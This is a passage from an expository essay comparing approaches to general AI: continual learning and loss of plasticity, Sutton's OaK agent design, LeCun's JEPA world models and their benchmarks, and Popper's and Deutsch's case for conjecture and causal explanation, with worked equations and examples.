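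*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, *Nature*, 2024) documents this problem in detail. Loss of plasticity means that a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. It is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets old material as it learns new material.

The first experiment used 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, which give about half a million possible pairs. A network learned to distinguish one pair, such as cats and houses, from 600 pictures of each. It was then tested on 100 new pictures of each before moving on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores would mean that the network was losing its ability to learn. Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has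 no hidden layers, and some did worse.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old ones. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it became less accurate, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The most severe failure came in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. Even when the friction between the ant's feet and the floor stayed constant, performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. In the failing networks, many units had become inactive, the rest had become more alike, and the weights (the strengths of the connections)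 had kept growing.

A network begins with random weights, which give its units a variety of roles, and ordinary training gradually uses up this variety. The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, keeps adding some back. At every update it does the following:

1. It adjusts all the weights by ordinary backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss.
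2. It updates a running estimate $u$ of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit with output 0.5 and outgoing weights 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 has a current contribution of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

3. It adds a small fraction of the units that are past a minimum age to a running count. When the count for a layer passes 1, it selects the eligible unit with the lowest $u$.
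4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its age and its $u$.

A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and the minimum age gives it time to become useful. Replacement is rare. In the 100-class experiment, the fraction replaced was one in 100,000 per update, so a layer of 512 units replaced one about every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. PPO kept improving on the walking task with constant friction when Dohare and colleagues combined continual backpropagation with a slight penalty on large weights.

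They conclude that sustained deep learning requires a random component in addition to gradient descent. But on their ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights was enough by itself to keep a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, which counts against so strong a claim. They also didn't test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much, so their experiments don't show how badly the problem affects today's largest systems.

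Later work has looked for the cause of plasticity loss. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity. However, they can represent only linear relationships, so a useful network has to balance linear and nonlinear behaviour. Studies cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) examine other possible causes, including inactive units and the curvature of the loss.

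### The OaK architecture

Sutton's design for a complete agent is called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. According to the NeurIPS abstract for *The Oak Architecture*, every part of the agent learns continually, and each weight has its own step size, which controls how far one example can move that weight. The agent also learns the step sizes. Sutton says in the interview that this makes catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", because most weights would have tiny step sizes and a new example would change only the few that need changing.

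The third special feature is that the agent forms its own abstractions. Suppose that a delivery robot has learned to detect when a lift door is open. OaK turns this feature into a subproblem, which is to bring about an open lift door without sacrificing too much of the main reward. The robot then learns an option, meaning a way of acting together with a condition for stopping, that solves the subproblem. Next it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect or lose on the way. Finally, it plans with the model:

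$$\text{value of an option} = \text{expected reward on the way} + \text{expected value of where it ends}$$

Suppose a delivery is worth 100 points and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. If the robot needs a minute to get the lift door open and 30 seconds to ride up, it earns 91 points. Taking the ramp for four minutes earns 76. The robot can choose the lift by comparing two short chains of options, without simulating every turn of its wheels. If the lift slows down and the wait grows to five minutes, the robot's updated model predicts only 67 points for that route, so it takes the ramp. The robot creates its own subproblems, although the designers still set the main reward.

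OaK is a research programme more than a working system. The blogger galtay, who heard Sutton present it in 2025, felt that Sutton hadn't fully worked out the ideas. Sutton overstates the case when he says in the interview that the field has no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Silver and Sutton cite a system that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Javed narrows the claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered itself.

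### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

In July 2026, Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab with Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan in real time on just 20 watts, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

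Javed accepts that this is impossible now, since storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts on its own. Sutton's calculation assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would bring a 2,000-watt system down to 20 watts in ten years. Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept this. That may be true, but if early results are expected to be poor, they will be only weak evidence against the approach.

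Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is larger and takes a different route. Kahn (2026), in *Exclusive: Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put its value at $5 billion in September and reported that the company wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports that it chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its planned "superlearner" as a system that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining.

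Oak Lab doesn't go that far. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards, and Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Sequoia Capital, where Huang and Lin work, has invested in both companies. Nichols (2026) reported the Oak Lab investment in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*. These announcements describe aims, staff, money and computing power, but include no experiments to show which route works better.

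### How much current models already learn from experience

A defender of the standard method can reply that leading models already learn from outcomes. The verifiers used in their training supply what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton treat DeepSeek's reasoning model as a sign that the transition to learning from experience may have begun. The mathematical results of late 2026 fit the standard method and Silver and Sutton's expectation that learning from outcomes would take AI beyond human data equally well.

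Sutton considers games and mathematics special cases, because the system doesn't have to learn what its moves will do. The proof assistant Lean, for example, determines exactly what follows from each step of a proof, but no program can determine exactly what will follow from a change of diet or a business decision.

Javed's main complaint is that models stop learning once people start to use them. One partial exception is Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which updates its code-completion model, Tab, on data from its users. Javed accepts this as continual learning but thinks it is inefficient, because an update combines data from thousands of people and no user can teach a personal copy something specific.

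Models with fixed weights can also adapt to whatever is in their context, as Chinchilla did when it compressed images. Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning includes this kind of adaptation, although Sutton now insists that the weights must change. Javed defends the stricter view by citing people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. Their brains have replaced knowledge that had been true for decades. It is an open question whether an AI system could make such a deep change with notes and a long context, but researchers could test it.

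### The cost of trial and error

One objection to learning only from experience is that human data gives an agent a head start. Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment showed that reward alone can fail when the right behaviour is very rare, as it is in nearly every difficult task for an agent that begins with no knowledge. Lin similarly says in the interview that schooling passes on 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge far faster than experience could. Javed agrees, and wants agents to encounter human culture as part of their experience. The objection is more serious for Ineffable Intelligence. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it had the exact rules and could practise easily.

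Practice is slow outside simulations. In a version of the walking experiment with changing friction, the simulated ant had 2 million time steps to adapt to each floor. A health assistant that tried one recommendation a day would need almost 5,500 years to make as many attempts, and some of its recommendations could hurt people. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials take time, and suggest that the delay might naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

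Developers usually get round this with simulators. Huang notes in the interview that many newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed replies that engineers had to find and fix each mismatch between the simulator and reality, and that this isn't practical for every problem worth solving. Javed and Sutton want the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it whenever a prediction fails.

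Learning from experience should work well where mistakes do little harm. But a learned model is least reliable about actions the agent has never tried, and in medicine or driving some of those actions are too dangerous to try. People have already made many of these mistakes and written about them, so human data is often a safer source for learning about dangerous actions.

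## The case for predicting abstract representations instead of raw data

Javed and Sutton want an agent to learn its own simulator of the world. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, also thinks that intelligence requires a world model. He thinks a system that must predict every pixel of a video wastes capacity on details that are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. He proposes that the system instead learn an abstract representation of what it sees and predict how that representation will change.

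LeCun sketched this approach in a 2022 position paper. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, he suggested there that people may be able to act well in situations they have never encountered because they have internal models of how the world works. In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, also reports his favourite comparison: a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

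### The cost of predicting every pixel

Suppose a camera films a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day. Physics determines the ball's next position. The leaves cover 1,000 pixels, and each pixel's brightness varies randomly with a variance of 1. A model that predicts every pixel can't get its total squared error below about 1,000. If learning how the ball moves removes an error of 1, the total falls by only about 0.1%. A model that predicts a representation containing the ball but not the leaves could remove its entire error by learning the same thing.

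Pure noise, as in the example, takes up little of a model's capacity, because the best forecast for it is a constant. The larger problem is partly predictable detail, such as the texture of bark or the drift of shadows, which takes up much more. Each regularity in such detail lowers the loss a little, so the model learns it whether or not it is useful.

AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), a statement from the company LeCun co-founded, objects to generative prediction only for data from cameras and other sensors, and accepts that it has been "astonishingly successful" for language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the many robot models that generate video of the future before acting. This is slow and uses much of the computation on redundant pixels, so their own model predicts compact visual subgoals instead.

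### Compounding errors

LeCun has also argued that models that generate text one token at a time must fail on long answers. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, then an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 500-token answer about 0.7% of the time.

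This formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and permanent. In practice, many tokens are only a matter of wording. If just ten of the 500 could ruin the answer, the chance of success is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Models can also notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose that a model still goes wrong at 1% of steps, but once it is wrong has a probability $r$ of 20% of recovering at each step. After many steps, the probability that it is on course settles at

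$$\frac{r}{r+e} = \frac{0.20}{0.21} \approx 95\%$$

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A system that couldn't correct itself would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting every line right. The argument therefore explains why models need ways to find and fix mistakes, but it doesn't show that long outputs are impossible.

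### A child's eyes and a model's text

In July 2026, LeCun argued in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. The usual calculation gives a four-year-old 16,000 waking hours and assumes that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{terabytes}$$

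The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 68 terabytes, so the child has received somewhat more raw data than the model.

However, successive views of the same room are nearly identical. If a video compressor could shrink the child's input 100-fold, about 1 terabyte would remain. A language model with a loss of 2 nats per token can encode each token in 2.9 bits, which leaves about 6 terabytes of text, more than the child's compressed input. The redundancy in visual input may still be useful, since a learner needs regularities to learn from. But the quantity of visual input can't be essential, because people born blind also develop general intelligence, with far less sensory data.

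Even if LeCun is right about the quantities, they are only a reason to train on video rather than text. A generative model could train on the same video, so the quantities are no reason to predict representations instead of pixels.

### How a JEPA learns

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is LeCun's alternative. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, present one of the simplest versions. It learns from recorded video of simulated robots and the actions they took, without rewards, in four steps:

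1. An encoder turns the current frame into a short list of numbers, $z_t$, which is its representation. LeWorldModel uses 192 numbers. (A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000.)
2. A predictor takes $z_t$ and the robot's action $a_t$, and produces a forecast $\hat z_{t+1}$ of the next representation.
3. The encoder turns the actual next frame into $z_{t+1}$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor together to reduce the squared distance between forecast and result:

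$$\text{prediction loss} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

If a representation had only two numbers, and the model predicted (0.8, −0.2) when the actual values were (1.0, 0.1), the squared-error loss would be 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The encoder can leave out the leaves because the model never has to reconstruct the frame.

This is still predictive learning, and people still choose the system's goals.

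Because the encoder produces the target as well as the input, training has an easy but useless solution, called collapse. If the encoder gives every frame the same representation, the predictor can always forecast it correctly and the loss is zero, but the representation contains no information. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained LeWorldModel without its protection against collapse and could recover nothing about the robot, the objects or the actions from its representations.

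Earlier JEPAs avoided collapse in more complicated ways. DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder pretrained on a huge collection of images. PLDM trains its own encoder but needs a loss with seven terms. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, only requires that the representations follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution across many frames, meaning a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. LeWorldModel applies the same constraint.

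Testing the shape of a distribution in 192 dimensions is hard, so the method looks at it from many angles. It picks random directions (1,024 of them in LeWorldModel) and projects every representation onto each one, which gives a single number $h$ per frame and direction. It then measures how far the values of $h$ are from a standard bell curve. A theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches. The total loss is

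$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{average distance from a bell curve}$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ by default.

The distance comes from a statistical test by Epps and Pulley. For a standard bell curve, the average of $\cos(th)$ is $e^{-t^2/2}$, which is 0.61 at $t=1$ and 0.14 at $t=2$. If the encoder collapsed and every $h$ were 0, the average would be 1 at both values of $t$, and the penalty would be large. The encoder has to give different frames different representations to lower the penalty, and make those differences predictable to lower the prediction loss.

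But a feature can be predictable without being useful. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which JEPAs favoured distractions that persist over time, such as an unchanging background pattern, which is very easy to predict.

### Planning by rolling the model forward

A person gives LeWorldModel a task by supplying an image of the goal. The system encodes the current frame and the goal image, then tries out sequences of actions inside the model. For each sequence, it feeds each of the predictor's forecasts back in as the next input, and measures the squared distance between the last forecast and the encoded goal image.

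Suppose the representation is a single number, the goal is at 3, and three action sequences end at 1.0, 2.6 and 4.1. Their squared distances from the goal are 4.00, 0.16 and 1.21. The planner keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. Sutton's OaK would also choose actions by comparing predicted outcomes, but it would plan with whole skills, while LeWorldModel plans individual movements.

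Errors compound here too, because each forecast builds on the previous one. Maes and colleagues deal with this by having the robot carry out only the first few actions of a plan, then look at the new frame and plan again.

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. On Push-T, a task in which a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, it outperformed both DINO-WM and PLDM. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions. DINO-WM and PLDM both did better at the easiest task, moving between two rooms, perhaps because such a simple environment varies too little to fill a 192-dimensional bell curve.

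Maes and colleagues also measured how much the model's prediction error rose after impossible events. The error rose sharply when an object teleported, but didn't rise significantly when an object suddenly changed colour. This suggests that the representation puts more weight on where things are than on how they look.

### When a JEPA recovers the hidden variables

A representation can be predictable and still mix up a block's position with its colour. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that this can't happen under certain conditions. In their setting, the world has hidden variables $z$, such as the angles of a robot's joints, and an unknown process turns them into images. Let $h(z)$ be the encoder's representation of the image produced from $z$. The encoder succeeds if $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The representation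 then contains all the variables, undistorted, although the axes may be turned or flipped.

Klindt and colleagues make three general assumptions about the world. The hidden variables are independent of each other, their distribution stays the same over time, and each one changes by a function of its own value plus independent noise. The main theorem also requires the variables to be Gaussian and to change as follows:

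$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between consecutive moments. LeJEPA moves $h(z)$ and $h(z')$ closer together while keeping $h(z)$ Gaussian. The theorem is that the loss is minimal only when $h(z) = Qz$.

The reason is that distortion makes a representation harder to predict. Each number in it can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \ldots$ of its variance. Its correlation with its own next value is

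$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, a purely linear representation has a correlation of 0.9, while a representation that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.72 + 0.162 = 0.882. Any curvature lowers the correlation and so raises the loss.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds satisfying the three general assumptions, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. They also show that planning with the recovered variables gives the same plan as planning with the true ones, as long as rotating the axes doesn't change the costs. Distance to a goal meets this condition. They checked the proofs in Lean, taking some standard background results as given.

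An experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm showed that these assumptions are demanding. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process with a high $\rho$, the representation recovered 95% of their variation. When they used the movements of an agent pursuing goals, it never recovered more than 50%. Such an agent visits a narrow and uneven range of positions, which breaks several of the assumptions. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data by something close to a random walk, which is easy for a simulated arm but would be dangerous for a car.

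The theorem covers the state of the world, not the effects of actions, so it does not establish whether a JEPA that takes actions into account also recovers causal mechanisms.

### Failure under mild visual changes

If a JEPA ignores irrelevant detail, it should cope with a new background colour. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, a platform for testing world models, changed one feature of Push-T at a time and measured how often planning succeeded:

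| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Agent's colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Agent's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWorldModel reached a 94% success rate on Push-T in the platform's test under familiar conditions. A new size or shape can change how the agent and the block interact, so some loss of success is understandable. Changing the background colour reduced LeWorldModel's success the most, even though it has no effect on the physics. This is probably because training on only one background did not teach the encoder to ignore others.

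In the same study, prediction error barely differed between successful and failed plans, so a low average error was a poor guide to whether the model would be useful for acting.

JEPAs may still handle irrelevant detail better than generative models. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that visual distractors affected a JEPA's representation far less than one designed to reconstruct images. A model that combined prediction and action controlled robots about as well as an ordinary policy of the same size.

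### LeWAM and physical robots

LeWorldModel begins its search with random actions, which are unlikely to include a good plan when a task needs many precise contacts. LeWAM, a 17-million-parameter model that Fu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, also learns to propose actions. It trains an encoder, a predictor and a policy together, so learning to choose actions also shapes the representation. (The NVIDIA model of the same name is a different model.)

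The policy learns by flow matching. Training mixes a recorded sequence of actions $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, and the network learns to output $A - \varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the actions. To propose a new sequence, the policy starts from fresh noise and moves in small steps along the directions it has learned. LeWAM samples several proposals this way. It then calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted distance to the goal, and adjusts the actions to reduce that distance.

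Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on goals 100 steps away, and planning was 32.3 times faster. Much of the improvement probably comes from imitating recorded actions, since the policy averaged 86.7% success on four of the tasks without planning. On Push-T, planning added 14.7 percentage points.

The results on physical robots were less impressive. Over three tasks with 30 attempts each, LeWAM succeeded 33.3% of the time, compared with 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, an established method that imitates demonstrations, and 28.9% for π0.5, a much larger model. LeWAM needed about a thirteenth of π0.5's computation but no less than Diffusion Policy. The robots followed LeWAM's policy directly, so these trials didn't test planning with its world model.

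*La-JEPA* (November 2026) reports stronger results from compact robot policies in simulation. One policy succeeded 95.2% of the time on 20 tasks in clean scenes, but only 56.5% of the time when the scenes were randomised. In the randomised scenes, it still beat JEPA-WAM, a similar model built on a pretrained language model, by 19.6 percentage points.

### AMI Labs and the generative rivals

After leaving Meta, LeCun co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). In March 2026, the company announced a $1.03 billion seed round at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. It hopes to use world models in areas such as industrial control, robotics and healthcare.

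AMI has shown little in public so far. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that Michael Rabbat, one of AMI's founders, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans. In October, French Tech Journal (2026) drew attention to H-JEPA, a hierarchical version that works on more than one timescale, because all five authors gave AMI as their affiliation. Most earlier papers by AMI's researchers had ties to previous employers. Outsiders can therefore judge the approach mainly by small research models.

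World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, takes a generative approach. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes both founders defining a world model. LeCun says it lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions, while Li says it learns "the statistical structure of space and time", including how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured.

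World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that predicts raw data. Given a few images and their camera positions, Atlas generates new views, video and three-dimensional scenes, producing each element in turn by gradually removing noise. Its average relative error in reconstructing scenes was about 2.5%, against 2.9% for the best specialised open-source model. World Labs trained increasingly large versions and reports that each increase in compute brought new capabilities, but it gives no figures for how performance rises with compute.

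Atlas is evidence against the claim that generative methods work badly on camera data. It is weaker evidence about action, since a model can draw a kitchen from a new angle without being able to predict what will happen if a robot pushes a cup off the table. However, World Labs uses Atlas to help build simulations in which robots can practise.

The two approaches are also more similar than the debate makes them seem. Atlas is a latent diffusion model, which generates a compressed representation and then decodes it into an image. The main disagreement is whether a representation has to keep enough detail to redraw the scene. The best test would be to train large models of both kinds on the same video with the same compute, and compare how well they plan in unfamiliar surroundings. LeWorldModel and LeWAM, with 15 and 17 million parameters, are too small to show whether JEPAs would improve with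 scale as language models have.

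## The case for conjecture, criticism and causal explanation

A JEPA changes what a system predicts, but the system still learns by lowering its prediction error. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch hold that knowledge grows through a different process, in which people guess at explanations, look for errors in their guesses, and replace the ones that fail. If they are right, a system trained only to predict has the wrong aim, however abstract its representations are. Marcus Thomas turned this philosophy into a proposal for AGI in a two-part work, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence* (2025).

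### Popper's rejection of induction

Induction means inferring a general rule from particular cases. Popper, in *The Problem of Induction*, points out that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that experience can't justify induction, because anyone who appeals to experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

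Popper (1962) accepts Hume's logic but thinks science can do without induction. A single observation of a planet's orbit can contradict Kepler's laws, although no number of observations can prove them. Scientists can therefore propose a theory, work out what it predicts, and discard it if the predictions fail. Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* describes this cycle as using only deduction. Popper adds that every observation depends on interpretation, so a refutation can be mistaken.

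Hume also thought that people come to expect regularities through repetition. Popper replies that one experience can be enough, citing a report of puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette once and ran away. Days later they ran away again, sneezing, at the sight of a cigarette or even a roll of white paper. More fundamentally, Popper argues that no two situations are exactly alike, so a learner must already treat them as similar before the second can count as a repetition. Repetition therefore can't be the source of all expectations.

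Machine learning is consistent with this, because every learning algorithm starts with assumptions about which patterns are simple or similar. Solomonoff induction, for example, gives more weight to shorter programs. The disagreement is about how a learner can improve on its initial assumptions.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch follows Popper closely but puts explanation at the centre. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), he describes a scientific explanation as a statement of what exists, how it behaves, and how that accounts for what people observe. He considers an explanation bad if it seems not to account for the observations, if it conflicts with other good explanations, or if someone could easily adapt it to account for anything.

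Deutsch has often illustrated the last fault with the seasons. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A believer who learned that Australia is warm when Greece is cold could add that Demeter's grief drives the warmth south. The theory that the Earth's tilted axis causes the seasons implies that they are opposite in the two hemispheres. Nobody can remove that implication without giving up the theory, so the theory is hard to vary, unlike the myth. But a model that predicts temperatures in Athens could have the same loss whichever explanation is true.

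On this account, scientists reject most theories as bad explanations without testing them, and a failed prediction isn't enough to refute a theory unless there is a good rival theory. For example, when neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, the only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. It could tell engineers that their spaceship would explode on take-off, but not how to design a better one. The engineers could ask it about millions of designs, much as AI systems now search for answers by checking candidates with a verifier. That works when promising designs are common or each failure gives a clue to an improvement. Otherwise the engineers need an idea of where to look, which an explanation can give them.

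Deutsch accepts that machines can think. An essay on the Oxford Martin School website argues that AGI must be possible because computers can in principle emulate any physical process. But *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) argues that Bayesian updating, which revises the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence arrives, can only adjust existing guesses or choose among them. Deutsch concludes that developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, and expects that testing an AGI during its creation could even be counterproductive. This position is awkward for a follower of Popper, who should be able to say what result would refute the claim that training can't produce a thinker. Deutsch offers only Turing's supposition that people will know an AGI when they see one.

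Popper's view also has a practical difficulty. An engineer may have to choose between a theory of bridges that has survived a century of tests and a new, untested one. If evidence never supports a theory, it is unclear why the engineer should prefer the old one. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) notes that Popper's answer has satisfied few people. Deutsch's account helps a little, because there are rarely even two good explanations of the same thing to choose between, but a machine that has to act will still face that choice sometimes.

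### Popper and Miller's argument against Bayesian support

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, argue that evidence $E$ never supports the part of a hypothesis $H$ that goes beyond $E$, even when it makes $H$ more probable. If they are right, Bayesian statistics does not offer the way round Hume's problem of induction that it seems to, where raising the probability of $H$ appears to support everything $H$ says.

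Suppose a lake has two swans, which are usually the same colour. Before looking, an observer gives a 40% chance that both are white, a 40% chance that both are black, and a 10% chance to each of the two mixed cases. Let $H$ be "both are white" and $E$ be "the first is white". Seeing that the first swan is white raises the probability of $H$ from 40% to 80%.

Popper and Miller split $H$ into two statements that together are equivalent to it. The statement "$H$ or $E$" follows logically from $E$. The statement "$H$ or not $E$" is, they say, what $H$ adds to $E$. The change in the probability of $H$ is the sum of the changes in these two:

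$$\underbrace{0.8-0.4}_{H} \;=\; \underbrace{(1-0.5)}_{H \text{ or } E} \;+\; \underbrace{(0.8-0.9)}_{H \text{ or not } E}$$

The last term equals $-(1-P(H|E))(1-P(E))$, so it is never positive. Popper and Miller conclude that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

The algebra is correct, but the interpretation is doubtful. A Bayesian can reply that $H$ adds to $E$ the claim that the second swan is white, and the probability of that claim rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Popper and Miller could split this claim too, since "the first or the second is white" follows from $E$. *On the alleged impossibility of inductive probability* (Eells, 1988) answers that evidence can support a statement it implies without the support being purely deductive. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* objects that the proof is only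 as good as its definition of what a hypothesis adds. It also relays Townsend's point that treating the first term as deductive support has absurd consequences. In the swan example, "both are black" would get 0.1 of deductive support from the sight of a white first swan, which refutes it.

The rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is what matters for AI, because a predictor needs to learn exactly this, and Popper and Miller's theorem doesn't prevent it. But Deutsch's simpler point still holds. The observer started with four possibilities, and no amount of updating would have added a fifth, such as one of the birds being a goose.

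### Errors that training can't reach

Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, not as skill at existing tasks. One of Thomas's measures, the explanatory creation rate, is the total severity of the tests that new explanations survive, divided by the resources used. It includes only explanations that the system's earlier knowledge didn't imply and that change what the system expects to happen when someone intervenes.

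Suppose a laboratory uses 4 units of resources to produce a new account of how a virus spreads and a more accurate forecast of cases. The account survives tests with severities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the forecast adds nothing to the score, so the rate is (0.9 + 0.7)/4 = 0.4. By this measure, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would score zero, because a theorem follows from axioms people already had and doesn't describe the effects of interventions. A definition that excludes mathematics is too narrow for general intelligence, though Thomas presents the measure as one of several possibilities.

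Thomas thinks a general intelligence must be able to revise its own hypothesis space, the set of all theories it can represent, through conjecture and criticism. Training a network doesn't do this, because the architecture determines which functions the network can compute, and training searches among them for one with a low loss. Thomas thinks training can pass on existing explanations but can't create new ones.

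Some errors therefore remain however much data the system gets, because it can't represent the correction. Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A model with variables only for stress, diet and acid could have fitted patients' records ever more closely, but until somebody added a variable for bacteria, it couldn't have represented the idea that a bacterium causes many ulcers and antibiotics can cure them.

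### Identical data, different effects

Thomas's strongest argument is that two worlds can produce exactly the same observations but respond differently to the same action. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that agree 90% of the time. Both are 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in another 45%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5%. At least three mechanisms could produce these data:

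| Mechanism | $P(Y=1)$ after observing $X=1$ | $P(Y=1)$ after setting $X=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ is a coin toss, and $Y$ copies it 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $Y$ is a coin toss, and $X$ copies it 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A hidden coin toss determines $X$, and $Y$ copies the coin 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the second case, setting $X$ to 1 breaks the link from $Y$ to $X$ and leaves $Y$ unchanged, just as pushing a barometer's needle towards "fair" leaves the weather unchanged. The same happens in the third case.

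The three mechanisms give every possible set of observations the same probability. A perfect predictor would have an average loss of 1.02 nats per pair under all of them, and a trillion pairs would leave a Bayesian's odds between them unchanged. Experiments can separate them quickly. Suppose that someone sets $X=1$ ten times and $Y$ is 1 in nine of them. This sequence is about 40 times as probable if $X$ causes Y as under either alternative:

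$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.5^{10}} \approx 40$$

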